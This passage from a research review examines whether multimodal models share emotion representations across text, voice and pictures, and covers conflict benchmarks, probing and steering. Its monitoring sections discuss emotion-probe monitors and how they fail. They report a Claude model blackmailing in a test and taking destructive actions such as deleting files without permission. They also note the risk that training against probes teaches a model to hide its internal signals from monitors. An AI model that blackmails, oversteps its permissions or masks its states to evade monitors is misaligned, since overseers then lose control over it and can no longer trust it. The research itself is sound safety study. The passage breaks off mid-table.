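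An early resemblance to text would be compatible with the route that Zhang and colleagues traced. At the picture positions, the model's representation of a sad face could resemble its representation of the word "sad" from the first layers, even if the sadness starts to affect the answer only when attention carries it to the query in the middle layers.

Researchers can trace sound in a similar way. *AudioLens* (2025) uses the logit lens to find the layers at which audio models identify attributes of a recording. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) adds activation patching, using questions about clips that a model answers correctly only when it receives the sound. The researchers blank out the sound, then restore the original activations at the audio positions in one band of layers. To trace the emotion in a voice, researchers could replace the original and blanked clips with a sad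 and a neutral reading of "the keys are on the table". In a model that also accepts pictures, they could then check whether the emotion in a voice reaches the query at the same layers, and along the same direction, as the emotion in a face.

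## Conflict tests: what happens when words, voice and face disagree

Suppose someone says "We finally adopted a puppy" in a low, tearful voice. A model that only transcribes the recording will represent joy, just as it does when it reads the sentence. An emotion probe would then transfer between audio and text even though the model ignores tone of voice. When words and voice express the same emotion, this looks identical to a representation shared between text and tone of voice, but recordings in which words and voice conflict can distinguish the two.

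### Words against voice

*Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) used speech generators to create such conflicts. Three generators spoke each of 104 sentences, whose words were angry, happy, sad or neutral, in all four tones. The researchers then told four audio models to name the emotion from the tone of voice alone and ignore the meaning of the words.

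When a sentence contained the emotion word itself, such as "happy", the models' answers matched the words 80 to 100 per cent of the time and the voice only 25 to 29 per cent. The voice matches the words in only one of the four versions of each sentence, so a model that always follows the words is right about the voice 25 per cent of the time. Random guessing would also score 25 per cent on the voice, but it would not match the words this often. Human listeners identified the intended tone in 39 to 62 per cent of clips, depending on the generator, so the voices were often ambiguous but contained information that the models did not use.

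This tendency to answer from the words, called lexical dominance, does not explain every error. For neutral sentences, Audio Flamingo 3 named the tone correctly 38 to 41 per cent of the time, but Qwen2-Audio did so only 21 to 27 per cent of the time. Qwen2-Audio also rarely answered "neutral", so its answers were based on neither the voice nor the words.

A model might also do better if the question made clear that voice and words can differ. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked for the emotion of the voice and the sentiment of the words in one question. Audio Flamingo 3 got both right 88 per cent of the time for angry voices with negative words, but only 44 per cent of the time for angry voices with positive words. For the other three kinds of conflict, such as a sad voice with positive words, it got both right at most 13 per cent of the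 time. Three other models, including OpenAI's GPT-audio-mini, did no better on any conflict.

### Neutral words, sarcasm and laughter

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* tests several models, including the omni-modal ones used in many of the experiments on sharing. Its benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 questions in four conditions: neutral words spoken with emotion, matching words and voice, conflicting words and voice, and sounds without words, such as laughs and sighs. The conflicting clips are sarcastic remarks from television shows. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models. Two others that accept sound, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Baichuan-Omni-1.5, scored lower on average.

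| Condition | Input | Always naming the most frequent emotion | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni-30B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | Recording | 16.9 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 34.9 |
| Neutral words | Recording and transcript | 16.9 | 19.8 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| Matching | Recording | 26.5 | 36.6 | 42.4 | 37.6 |
| Matching | Recording and transcript | 26.5 | 38.6 | 43.1 | 40.2 |
| Conflicting | Recording | 39.0 | 38.5 | 37.4 | 36.9 |
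| Conflicting | Recording and transcript | 39.0 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| No words | Recording | 32.6 | 22.7 | 21.0 | 15.7 |

The first row shows that these models do more than transcribe, because all three scored well above a constant answer at identifying the emotion even though the words were neutral. But adding a transcript lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score from 34.0 to 19.8, although the recording was the same and already contained those words. The written neutral words apparently outweighed vocal information that the model could use without a transcript. The wording of the question also changed between the two tests, which may account for some of the drop.

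On the conflicting clips, most models did no better than they would have by always naming the most frequent emotion, so their accuracy is less informative than the emotions they chose. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly chose happiness, neutral, surprise or sadness from the transcript alone, but ridicule or frustration with the recording. The sound affected its answers but did not lead it to the specific emotion behind the sarcasm.

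Chen and colleagues found a flaw in the "matching" condition when they used LISTEN to test their own models. The labels often come from how the actor delivered a line, but LISTEN applies them to the words as well. For example, "Somebody please call 911" is labelled "happiness" even when the question is about its words. A text-only model agreed with the labels on only 36.9 per cent of 651 such questions. The words and voice therefore conflict in some of the "matching" clips too.

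### Newer models

Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, compared Qwen2-Audio with the newer Qwen2.5-Omni on recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles. Asked to describe the tone, Qwen2-Audio gave the right style 19.7 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-Omni 53.7 per cent, with 14.3 per cent as chance. The researchers also measured how much each model's answers depended on the words:

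word share = I(answer, words) / [I(answer, words) + I(answer, style)]

Here I is normalized mutual information, which measures how well one variable predicts another. The word share was 97.7 per cent for Qwen2-Audio and 27.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni. There are many more sentences than styles, which raises both figures, but the difference between the models remained when the researchers grouped the sentences into seven clusters.

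Most of this improvement is not in recognizing emotion. Qwen2.5-Omni identified 94 per cent of whispered clips and 85 per cent of laughing ones, but only 44 per cent of happy clips and 30 per cent of sad ones. In LISTEN, the larger and later Qwen3-Omni used the voice no better than Qwen2.5-Omni when the words were neutral.

The newest model in these tests is OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5, which Jing and Laban (2026) tested in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*. They scored naturally occurring mismatch by comparing the words with the voice on valence, arousal and dominance (a sense of control). On acted recordings of scripted emotional sentences, adding the sound to the transcript raised the model's accuracy from 84.7 to 87.3 per cent with one prompt and from 81.4 to 90.7 per cent with another. On dialogue from the television series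 *Friends*, adding the sound lowered accuracy with both prompts.

When the model received the audio, a one-standard-deviation increase in mismatch raised the odds of an error by 15 to 25 per cent across three collections. Jing and Laban attribute this to the difficulty of combining conflicting signals. However, in a collection of online opinion videos, the increase was just as large when the model received only the transcript, so the words in mismatched clips may also be harder to interpret. The gap has narrowed for some kinds of delivery, but these tests do not show that newer models reliably recognize an emotion in the voice when the words express a different one.

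### Where the emotion in the voice goes

A model that answers from the words may have lost the emotion in the voice before it reached the language model, leaving nothing to share with text, or it may have kept the information without using it. Koduru and colleagues and Chen and colleagues trained probes to recognize the delivery at successive stages of processing. The next table compares the accuracy of the probes with the accuracy of the models' own answers, in per cent.

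| Study | Model | Audio encoder | Adapter | Last layer of language model | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, five emotions | Qwen2-Audio | 75 | 75 | 59 | 36 |
| Chen and colleagues, five emotions | Kimi-Audio | 76 | 75 | 68 | 42 |
| Chen and colleagues, five emotions | Audio Flamingo 3 | 75 | 73 | 67 | 43 |
| Koduru and colleagues, seven styles | Qwen2-Audio | 82 | 78–81 | 78–80 | 20 |
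| Koduru and colleagues, seven styles | Qwen2.5-Omni | 84 | 81 | 74 | 54 |

The encoder and adapter lose little information about tone. In the first three rows, most of the decline happens gradually inside the language model, while the sentiment of the words becomes easier to decode, rising from 61–79 per cent at the adapter to 81–85 per cent at the last layer. Chen and colleagues' clips combine every tone with positive, negative and neutral words, so the words are almost no help in predicting the tone. The emotion in the voice and the emotion in the words therefore both remain decodable through the last layer, and there is no single layer where the words become dominant.

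Information that the model has but fails to use explains only part of the difference between the last two columns. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on more than 65,000 clips to choose from five emotions, whereas the models received no such training and chose from eight. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same kind of clips, accuracy on the voice rose to 75–78 per cent, which shows that the language model can learn to use the information. On recordings from other collections, accuracy changed much less, by −3.5 to +5.5 points.

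Koduru and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Omni follows the voice more closely because training it to generate speech kept information about delivery available in the language model. Two of their results count against this explanation. Their probes decoded delivery at the last layer at least as well in Qwen2-Audio, even though that model mostly ignores delivery. Chroma-4B also generates speech, but its word share was 84.4 per cent.

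*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) examined how far information about vocal emotion gets through the model towards the answer. The study used recordings with matched words and applied the logit lens at the position where the answer begins. In four of seven tests on emotion, the lens strongly favored the word for the correct emotion. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-Omni on one collection of recordings and Phi-4-Multimodal on both. On the collection where both models were exceptions, probes found almost no emotion at any layer of Phi-4's audio encoder, the clearest case of emotion being lost before it reaches the language model. This may help explain why the organization of emotions by valence and arousal replicated only partly in Phi-4.

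Even when the lens showed the right category, the models usually answered less accurately than when the researchers described the tone in writing. Adding a vector for the neglected category at the answer position made the models more likely to choose that category in general, instead of correcting only the wrong answers.

*Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) also places the failure after the encoder. Replacing the speech-recognition encoder with ones designed to preserve more of the sound did not improve emotion recognition, but retraining a few rows of the output matrix did. Each row gives the score of one word, so retraining the rows for the answer options is much like training a linear probe. The result confirms that the emotion information is present, but not that the model normally represents it in the format it uses for text. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable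 Language Model* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-12B, one of the models in the neuron study, has no dedicated speech encoder. Loss in such an encoder therefore can't explain the model's poor recognition of emotion in speech.

### Conflicts over facts

Text can also override sound when the conflict has nothing to do with emotion. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, gave models a recording and a text that contradicted it, and told them to trust the recording. GPT-4o followed the contradictory text 23.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent when a transcript replaced the recording. The transcript had the same content, so the model gave the recording less weight because it was audio.

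Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, looked for the components behind this preference. They found that Qwen2-Audio uses almost entirely different components to process spoken and written facts, but many of the same components to process the question and produce the answer in both cases. When they switched off the components important for text, the model followed the recording in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the task, up from 33 to 44 per cent.

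They conclude that the text components actively suppress the sound. The result would be the same if text and sound simply competed and the text had more weight, since removing one competitor always helps the other. Under either explanation, the sound's content was not lost. These tests set a recording against a separate text, so the result may not apply to conflicts between words and tone in a single recording, where both pass through the same encoder.

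### Voice against face

*Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) reports that models given video with sound rely too much on the sound. Its benchmark contains clips in which only the video or only the sound expresses the true emotion, as well as clips in which they agree. The paper attributes the bias to the very unequal numbers of video and audio tokens. But a soundtrack with speech contains words as well as a voice, so a model that relies more on the sound than on the face may be relying on the words.

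No one appears to have published a comparable benchmark of emotional conflict between a still picture and text, such as a tearful face with a cheerful caption. The iPod test on CLIP, in which a printed word overrode the rest of the picture, did not involve emotion.

### What fixed sentences control for

Some collections avoid conflicts by giving the words no emotion at all. In CREMA-D, 91 actors speak the same 12 neutral sentences in different emotions, and RAVDESS works in a similar way. To see what this achieves, suppose that an activation is the sum of three parts:

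activation = words + speaker + tone

If the angry and neutral recordings contain the same sentences by the same speakers, the parts due to words and speaker have the same average in both groups. Subtracting one group's average from the other's then leaves only the difference in tone. The result would be zero for a model that keeps only a perfect transcript. *CoCoEmo* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this subtraction to build emotion vectors for speech generators. The parts may not simply add up, because the same tone can mean different things with different words.

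Some collections of neutral sentences lack this control. LISTEN also draws on SAVEE, where most of the sentences differ from one emotion to another, so a probe could learn which sentences go with anger even if none of them reads as angry. Acted speech is also often exaggerated, and some models have already trained on these collections. Kimi-Audio's developers, for example, fine-tuned it on RAVDESS and SAVEE.

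The control supports some cross-modal results more than others. The steering experiments on Qwen2.5-Omni included this control because they used RAVDESS, but the transfer probes and *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* used other recordings.

### Whether the voice shares the concept

Lexical dominance is compatible with a shared concept of emotion. A model could have one representation of sadness that both words and voices activate, but that words activate more strongly. When the two conflict, its answers would follow the words, just as they would if the model processed tone separately. The probes that recover tone cannot distinguish between these possibilities either, because the researchers trained and tested them only on voices.

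Peng and Nuchged's results come closest to showing that voice and text share emotion representations. With the words held constant, the voice alone moved the activation towards a written emotion word. This suggests that at least some models end up representing vocal emotion in the same format as words. But the effect occurs at the answer position, after a question about the emotion, so it does not show that a sad voice and a sad sentence activate the same representation earlier.

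Chen and colleagues' clips would allow a more direct test. Researchers could build a sadness vector from stories and project the model's activation for each clip onto it. If the model only transcribes the speech, the projection should depend only on the words. If voices and text share a representation, a sad voice should increase the projection whatever the words are. If a sad voice doesn't increase it, but a probe trained on voices can still detect the sadness, the model represents vocal sadness separately from sadness in text.

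Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that text shares emotion concepts with pictures is stronger than the evidence for voices, because almost every recording of speech contains words that a model could transcribe, unlike a photograph of a face.

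## What shared emotion representations would allow in monitoring

Emotion vectors are easy to build from written stories, because a language model can generate thousands of labelled stories. If a multimodal model represents desperation the same way whatever the input, a probe built from stories should also detect that representation when a panicked voice message or a photograph of a flooded house triggers it. A developer could then monitor pictures and sound without collecting labelled examples of either.

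Sofroniew and colleagues propose the text version of such a monitor. It would measure vectors such as desperation and panic during training or deployment, and a spike would be an early warning that the model may be about to misbehave. The developer could then check the output more closely, call in a human reviewer or steer the model towards calm. The researchers suggest this might work better than a watchlist of specific bad behaviors, because desperation can occur in many situations that nobody thought to list.

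For the same monitor to work on pictures and voices, three conditions must hold.

1. Transfer: the score rises with the emotion when a picture or a voice conveys it.
2. Calibration: a given score means the same in every modality, so that one threshold suits them all.
3. Attribution: a high score reflects an emotion that shapes the model's own next action, rather than the emotion of the person shown or heard.

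The evidence for transfer is only partly encouraging. A monitor built from stories has to transfer from text to audio and images, but emotion probes in Qwen2.5-Omni transferred best into text. Most of what transferred was valence and arousal, so a monitor for desperation might respond just as strongly to a picture that suggests anger.

### One threshold for text and pictures

Even a probe that transfers well can raise far too many alarms, or too few. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that emotionally neutral texts have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, following a bell curve, and that the monitor raises an alarm above 2. If m is the mean for neutral inputs, the false alarm rate is

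1 − Φ(2 − m)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For text, m is 0 and the rate is 2.3 per cent. If the modality gap raises all picture scores by 1, the rate becomes 15.9 per cent. Suppose also that desperate texts have a mean score of 3.

| Input | Neutral mean | False alarms | Desperate mean | Desperate inputs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0 | 2.3% | 3 | 84.1% |
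| Pictures, scores shifted up by 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 4 | 97.7% |
| Pictures, scores shifted down by 1 | −1 | 0.1% | 2 | 50.0% |
| Pictures, no shift but a weaker signal | 0 | 2.3% | 0.75 | 10.6% |

False alarms matter because real cases are rare. If one text in 1,000 expresses desperation, about one alarm in 28 is genuine. With the upward shift for pictures, only one alarm in 163 is genuine, and reviewers may stop taking the alarms seriously. The downward shift is harder to notice because the monitor raises fewer alarms while missing half of the cases.

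The last row shows how a low cosine similarity between text and image vectors could reduce a text probe's score on images. It assumes that the similarity is 0.25, which is within the range Xing and colleagues found, and that a desperate picture moves the activations as far along the image vector as a desperate story moves them along the text vector. Only a quarter of the picture's movement is along the text vector, so the mean score is 0.75 instead of 3. Real results could be better, because a trained probe can give more weight to the directions that the modalities share.

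### Recalibrating the monitor

The simplest remedy is to center each modality separately, as in the toy example of the modality gap, but using its average for neutral inputs. This removes both shifts in the table but does not correct a difference in spread. If picture scores had a mean of 0 but a standard deviation of 2, the false alarm rate would again be 15.9 per cent. To correct this, the developer could also divide the scores by each modality's standard deviation, or set a separate threshold for each modality so that a fixed share of neutral inputs exceeds it.

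The difficulty is deciding what counts as a neutral picture. Portraits, screenshots and scanned invoices may have different averages, so a monitor centered on portraits could still give too many alarms on screenshots. Many messages also combine text with a picture, so neither the text average nor the picture average fits them exactly.

Centering doesn't fix the weak signal in the last row. For that, the developer could align the modalities by learning a rotation from the activations of pictures to those of their captions. This requires matched pairs, and the rotation, like Xing and colleagues' mappings between models, would be reliable only along directions in which the examples varied.

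The most direct remedy is to train the probe on labelled stories, pictures and recordings together. But this requires most of the labelling that a shared representation would have avoided, and the probe may learn the peculiarities of each dataset. Synthetic speech can reduce the amount of audio that has to be recorded, but if the generator reads a sad story in a flat voice, the probe learns to detect only sad words.

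### Detecting harmful requests

The closest existing monitors detect harmful requests rather than emotions. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but a model that refuses one in English text may comply when it comes in a rare language, a picture or a recording. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) detects these requests with small classifiers trained on the internal activations of the models already processing them.

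They first looked for the layer where activations for matching inputs, such as a picture and its caption, are most similar relative to those for mismatched ones, much as in the basic test of *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They then averaged that layer's activations over the whole input and used a classifier with two hidden layers to label them harmful or harmless.

| Modality | Model | Layer | Training data for the classifier | Average accuracy |
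|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 53 natural languages | Llama 3.3 70B | 57 of 81 | 2,800 texts in 37 languages, including ciphers | 86.2% |
| Image | Molmo-7B | 22 of 28 | About 3,500 pairs of image and question | 88.3% |
| Audio | LLaMA-Omni 8B | 21 of 32 | Synthetic speech made from the English texts | 93.1% |

Each modality has its own classifier and its own model, so these scores do not measure transfer between modalities. They show that the same approach works for all three, which is closer to decoding each modality separately than to finding a shared representation. The method for choosing a layer also doesn't guarantee that one threshold will work across modalities, because the modality gap largely cancels out of the comparison.

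The image score also does not measure false alarms. All the image benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that called everything harmful would score 100 per cent.

In the published results, the audio classifier averaged 95.3 per cent on five benchmarks that contain only harmful requests, and the text classifier averaged 91.7 per cent on the same requests in English. On the Jigsaw collection, which also contains harmless comments, the audio classifier scored 82.0 per cent and the text classifier 93.2 per cent. An audio classifier that labels too many inputs harmful would produce this pattern, as in the example with the upward shift. But the text classifier used a model almost nine times as large, which could also explain the audio classifier's lower score on Jigsaw.

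In an experiment on text, Verma and colleagues hid harmful and harmless requests inside lists, stacks and strings in Python programs. A classifier trained on ordinary English scored close to 50 per cent on these, no better than guessing, but reached nearly 100 per cent after fewer than five examples of the new format. If the same were true of pictures, a monitor might need only a few examples to be recalibrated for them. However, the harmful requests came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the collections apart.

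A monitor of this kind also depends on the model understanding the input. When requests appeared as text in images, the classifier detected 98.8 to 100 per cent of them in four disguises, such as rotated or mirrored text, but only 0.4 per cent of those in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. A monitor for vocal emotion would fail similarly wherever the audio encoder loses the emotion, as Phi-4-Multimodal's seems to do on some recordings.

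*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) later applied the same approach to omni-modal models, using OmniGuard as a baseline for its own safety method on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and MiniCPM-o-2.6. The researchers trained OmniGuard's classifier on a multimodal benchmark and a set of spoken requests, and chose a layer for each model by experiment (27, 20 and 22, respectively). Emotion probes also transferred best at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni. Steering is weak at that layer, but this does not matter for a monitor, which only has to read the activations.

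One could test cross-modal monitoring directly by training a classifier on written requests alone, then applying it to pictures and recordings in the same model without changing the threshold. The test would need both harmful and harmless examples in every modality.

### Emotion probes in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, includes results from emotion probes. Anthropic built these probes from stories, as it had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe inputs described in the card are written questions, tasks and transcripts.

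| Input | Result |
|---|---|
| 450 questions about the model's circumstances, such as being shut down | Less sadness than when a user expressed distress; earlier models showed similar profiles for both |
| 3,600 tasks, offered two at a time | Models tended to prefer tasks with higher arousal; valence had no consistent relation to preference |
| 40 episodes in which the model repeatedly wrote a different answer from the one it intended | "Stubborn" and "outraged" rose at the first error and fell when the model recovered |
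| A broken tool that returned nothing over 847 attempts | "Frustrated" peaked early; "desperate" built up gradually |
| Work sessions that led to destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission | Pleasant emotions were more active just before the action, unpleasant ones less |

Anthropic centered the probe scores for questions about the model's circumstances by subtracting the scores for simple factual questions. It also compared the probes with another model's ratings of the emotion in the written answers. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence. A low correlation could mean that a probe detects something that doesn't show in the text, or that the probe is noisy. In one answer, the depression probes were two standard deviations above their average, while the text was rated only 1.2 out of 10. But the probes may have responded to the subject of the answer,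 since the model was describing a feeling like resistance that it said was "not distress exactly".

Anthropic used a related method to monitor the model's training. It selected directions from a sparse autoencoder for concepts including distress, deception and reward hacking, and periodically sampled training transcripts. The system flagged a transcript if a direction's highest activation in it was in the top 1 per cent relative to a calibration set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and staff reviewed the most worrying ones. In one, a direction for guilt and shame became active when the model, which had no tool for deleting files, decided to empty them instead.

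A threshold at the top 1 per cent keeps the false alarm rate low for one direction, but with 20 independent directions, about 18 per cent of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. The monitor must therefore include sorting and review. Pictures or recordings would need their own calibration set.

Anthropic has continued to publish such measurements. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, covers emotion activations, according to the commentary *Opus 4.8 Part 2*.

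### Whose emotion raises the alarm

A probe may detect emotion in the material the model is processing, even if that emotion has no bearing on what the model will do. In the blackmail test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the "desperate" vector first became active while the model read an executive's plea to keep his affair secret, and only later while the model planned its own reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found that most of the strongest activations in training transcripts came from role-play or from emotional content in the prompt.

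Anthropic's card gives the same warning about Mythos Preview, since the probes respond to the emotions of any character. When the model had to choose the task where it could be most helpful, the "desperate" vector correlated most strongly with its choices, at 0.48, probably because people in desperate situations need help most. An alarm based on that vector alone might go off most often in conversations where the model is doing something useful. Photographs of accidents and recordings of crying callers would cause more false alarms.

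Anthropic's training monitor deals with this by discarding groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. For pictures and voices, a monitor could also measure only at the response positions. This would make calibration easier too, because the response is text whatever the input was.

In one published transcript, the model was checking an image and had settled on an answer of 22 words. The story-based "hysterical" vector became active as the model declared this answer absolutely final, then went back to look again. The emotion was in the model's own writing rather than in the image, so the example supports using the vector to measure emotion in the model's response. It does not show that the vector would respond to an emotional picture.

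Measuring the response may still not separate the two sources completely. In Qwen3-VL, emotion vectors added to a picture also affected answers about how the assistant felt. Claude represents the current speaker's and the other speaker's emotions separately in text, so a monitor could use the current-speaker vectors alone. Researchers would first have to check that a tearful face activates the other-speaker vectors. A simple test would be to show the model emotional or neutral photographs before an unrelated arithmetic problem and compare the current-speaker scores.

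### Training a model to hide the signal

A monitor can stop working if developers train the model to keep the monitor's score low. The model might become calmer, or it might learn to produce the same behavior without activating the probe. Sofroniew and colleagues worry that penalizing emotional language could similarly teach a model to mask its internal representations, and that this concealment might spread to other kinds of dishonesty. They base this concern on related findings about how bad behavior generalizes, and did not test it for emotions.

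The commentary *Opus 4.7 Part 3* applies the objection to Anthropic's practice. Because the company relies on both the model's statements about itself and its internal emotion representations, it risks optimizing both. Anthropic replies that it never used the monitored directions as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, though it did sometimes fix faulty tasks that the monitor had revealed.

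Repairing a broken task removes a cause of distress, which is much safer than rewarding the model for a low score. Some indirect pressure remains if developers keep changing the training until the alarms stop, but they could limit it by reserving some probes for evaluation only. Pictures might not provide an independent check on a model trained against a text probe, because if the representation is shared, the model might also hide for pictures what it learned to hide in text.

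### Emotions and misconduct

The case for an early warning depends on a link between certain emotions and bad behavior, like the one between desperation and blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in an earlier version of Mythos Preview, steering with "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely, while steering with frustration and paranoia made them less likely. Anthropic suspects that pleasant emotions lead the model to act at once, while unpleasant ones lead it to stop and consider the risks.

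A monitor that checks only for desperation could therefore miss a calm model that is about to damage a database. The developer could add an alarm for unusual calm during risky operations, but would then have to decide which emotion matters for which behavior. This need weakens the main advantage that Sofroniew and colleagues claim emotion monitoring has over a watchlist. Emotion scores would probably be more useful for choosing which transcripts to examine than for blocking actions automatically.

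Sofroniew and colleagues used written scenarios, and Xing and colleagues measured how models interpreted pictures. Neither group tested whether an emotional picture or voice changes misaligned behavior through these vectors. The pictures in Zhang and colleagues' experiments changed the tone of an unrelated story, but a gloomier tone is not evidence of misaligned behavior.

Researchers could extend the blackmail test by attaching a voice message to one of the emails, with the same words spoken in a panicked voice in one version and a neutral voice in the other. If the panicked voice raised both the "desperate" score before the reply and the rate of blackmail, they could repeat the test while removing the "desperate" vector from the activations. If the blackmail rate then fell to the rate with the neutral voice, that would show that the panicked voice had acted through the vector. If the rate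 stayed high, the voice would be affecting the model in a way that the monitor does not measure.

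## What shared emotion representations would allow in controlling written, spoken and drawn outputs

A developer can steer a model by adding an emotion vector while it produces output. If the model represented calm the same way in text, audio and images, one vector could make a written reply, a synthetic voice and an illustration calmer. Researchers have steered all three kinds of output, but only the image experiments clearly tested whether a vector from one modality works on another.

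### Changing the tone of written replies

Wang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Omni's written replies to text prompts, recordings from RAVDESS and emotional images from the EmoSet collection. They used the same four layers and the same classifier as in their comparison of layers. The table shows the average rise in the probability of the target emotion compared with unsteered replies.

| Input | Joy vector | Sadness vector | Anger vector |
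|---|---|---|---|
| 30 text prompts | +0.549 | +0.101 | +0.166 |
| 100 recordings | +0.670 | +0.361 | +0.282 |
| 102 pictures | +0.334 | +0.162 | +0.179 |

The differences between rows are hard to interpret because they depend on how much emotion the replies expressed before steering. A reply about a cheerful picture may already score high on joy, so steering has less room to raise the score.

These results probably don't show transfer between modalities, although they look like it. The researchers say the averages behind each vector come from their main collection, which has equal numbers of texts, recordings and pictures, so all three modalities probably contributed to each vector. If so, the experiment shows that one vector can control written tone in several contexts. To test transfer, researchers could build a vector from recordings alone and add it while the model answers a written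 prompt.

The effects on sadness and anger also depend on the judge. In GPT-5.5's scores for a larger set of 150 text prompts, joy rose by 0.246, compared with −0.007 for a random vector, but sadness rose by only 0.023 and anger by only 0.024. The two judges' scores for individual replies had a rank correlation of 0.81 for joy but only 0.19 for anger. GPT-5.5 scored only the replies to text prompts, so only the first classifier measured the larger sadness and anger effects for recordings and pictures.

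Wang and colleagues also checked whether each vector raised its own emotion more than any other. They took the rise in the intended emotion, subtracted the largest rise in another emotion, and required a difference above 0.15. Joy passed in both Qwen2.5-Omni (0.363) and Phi-4-Multimodal (0.469). Calm passed only in Phi-4, and the other three emotions failed in both models. In MiniCPM, the joy vector had no clear effect. So far, the evidence supports a control for joy in two models, but not a full set of emotion controls.

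### Side effects on the text

Steering towards joy raised Qwen2.5-Omni's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.62 to 8.39. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts existing text:

perplexity = 1 / (average probability of the actual next token)

The average, a geometric mean, fell from 17.8 to 11.9 per cent, or by about a third. Wang and colleagues consider this change moderate, since destructive steering pushes perplexity above 50. Some increase in perplexity is unsurprising, because steering a model towards joy should make it predict more cheerful words than an encyclopedia contains. GPT-5.5 rated the steered replies almost exactly as fluent as the unsteered ones.

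The researchers also gave the model school arithmetic problems. It solved 16 per cent without steering and 18 per cent with it. This is weak evidence that steering leaves arithmetic ability intact, because accuracy was already too low to fall much. The researchers limited replies to 80 tokens in the main experiments. If they did the same here, the model may often have reached the limit before giving an answer.

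Neither test measures whether the model still describes its input accurately. In one published example, the model described an angry picture in a negative tone without steering and in a celebratory tone with it. The classifier's probability of joy rose from 0.00 to 0.99, which counts as a success in the experiment but could be a serious error for a blind user who relies on the description.

### Steering a voice

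Moshi, an open model from the research lab Kyutai, listens and speaks at the same time. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* reports a four-step attempt to control the emotion in Moshi's voice.

1. Insert a real emotional recording into Moshi's output stream, together with its transcript, so that the model processes the recording as its own speech.
2. Average the residual stream near the end of 800 such recordings per emotion, and subtract the average for neutral recordings.
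3. Make Moshi speak 720 emotionally neutral sentences while adding the resulting vector at layers 0, 8 and 24.
4. Score the emotion with emotion2vec, a speech classifier, and count wrong words with Whisper.

The sentences are the same for every vector, so only the delivery can change the emotion score. The third column of the table gives the classifier's score for real recordings of the intended emotion.

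| Vector | Probability of intended emotion | Same score for real recordings | Probability of happiness | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.163 | 24.3% |
| Anger | 0.177 | 0.791 | 0.328 | 32.2% |
| Happiness | 0.481 | 0.663 | 0.481 | 61.8% |
| Sadness | 0.650 | 0.720 | 0.037 | 51.4% |
| Surprise | 0.136 | 0.593 | 0.463 | 71.5% |

Only the sadness vector came close to real speech. The anger and surprise vectors mainly made the voice sound happy. All four vectors made the speech harder to understand, whereas with random vectors of equal length the word error rate stayed between 21 and 29 per cent.

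The model distinguishes these emotions internally. A probe at layer 24 identified anger, happiness and surprise correctly 68 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. But the vectors for the three emotions point in similar directions. Anger vectors built from two separate groups of five speakers had a cosine similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.60 for anger and surprise. Changing the emotion from anger to surprise therefore made little more difference than changing the speakers.

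If s is the main direction that the emotion vectors share, one can remove part of it from a vector v:

v(β) = v − (1 − β)(v·s)s

Setting β = 1 leaves the vector unchanged, and β = 0 removes the shared direction completely. Removing half of it (β = 0.5) raised the probability of anger from 0.184 to 0.288 and halved the probability of happiness. Removing all of it lowered anger to 0.016, so the shared direction also helps make the voice sound angry. For surprise, removing the shared direction only made the results worse.

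Some of the remaining shortfall comes from Moshi's output stage. When the model reproduced real angry recordings without steering, the anger score fell from 0.791 to 0.315. Steering with the improved anger vector reaches 0.288, which is close to that limit.

Anger, happiness and surprise are all high-arousal emotions, so the shared direction may mostly represent arousal. In text models, the main axis among emotion vectors was usually valence. An anger vector from stories might therefore make a voice sound unpleasant without making it sound agitated, while one from recordings might make it sound agitated but not unpleasant. This would limit how well a single anger vector could control both writing and speech.

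### A voice that contradicts its words

A text-to-speech system receives its words in advance and determines only how they are spoken. *CoCoEmo* reports steering two of these systems, CosyVoice2 and IndexTTS2. In both, a language model turns the text into speech tokens and a second network turns the tokens into sound.

The team first tested which part of CosyVoice2 controls emotion. When only the language model received an emotional reference, the rise and fall of loudness differed widely between emotions, with an average agreement of 0.31 (1 means identical). When only the second network received it, agreement was 0.74. The researchers therefore added their vectors to the language model.

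The hardest test used lines in which the voice and the words expressed strongly different emotions, taken from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations.

| System | Method | Probability of target emotion | Word error rate | Naturalness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
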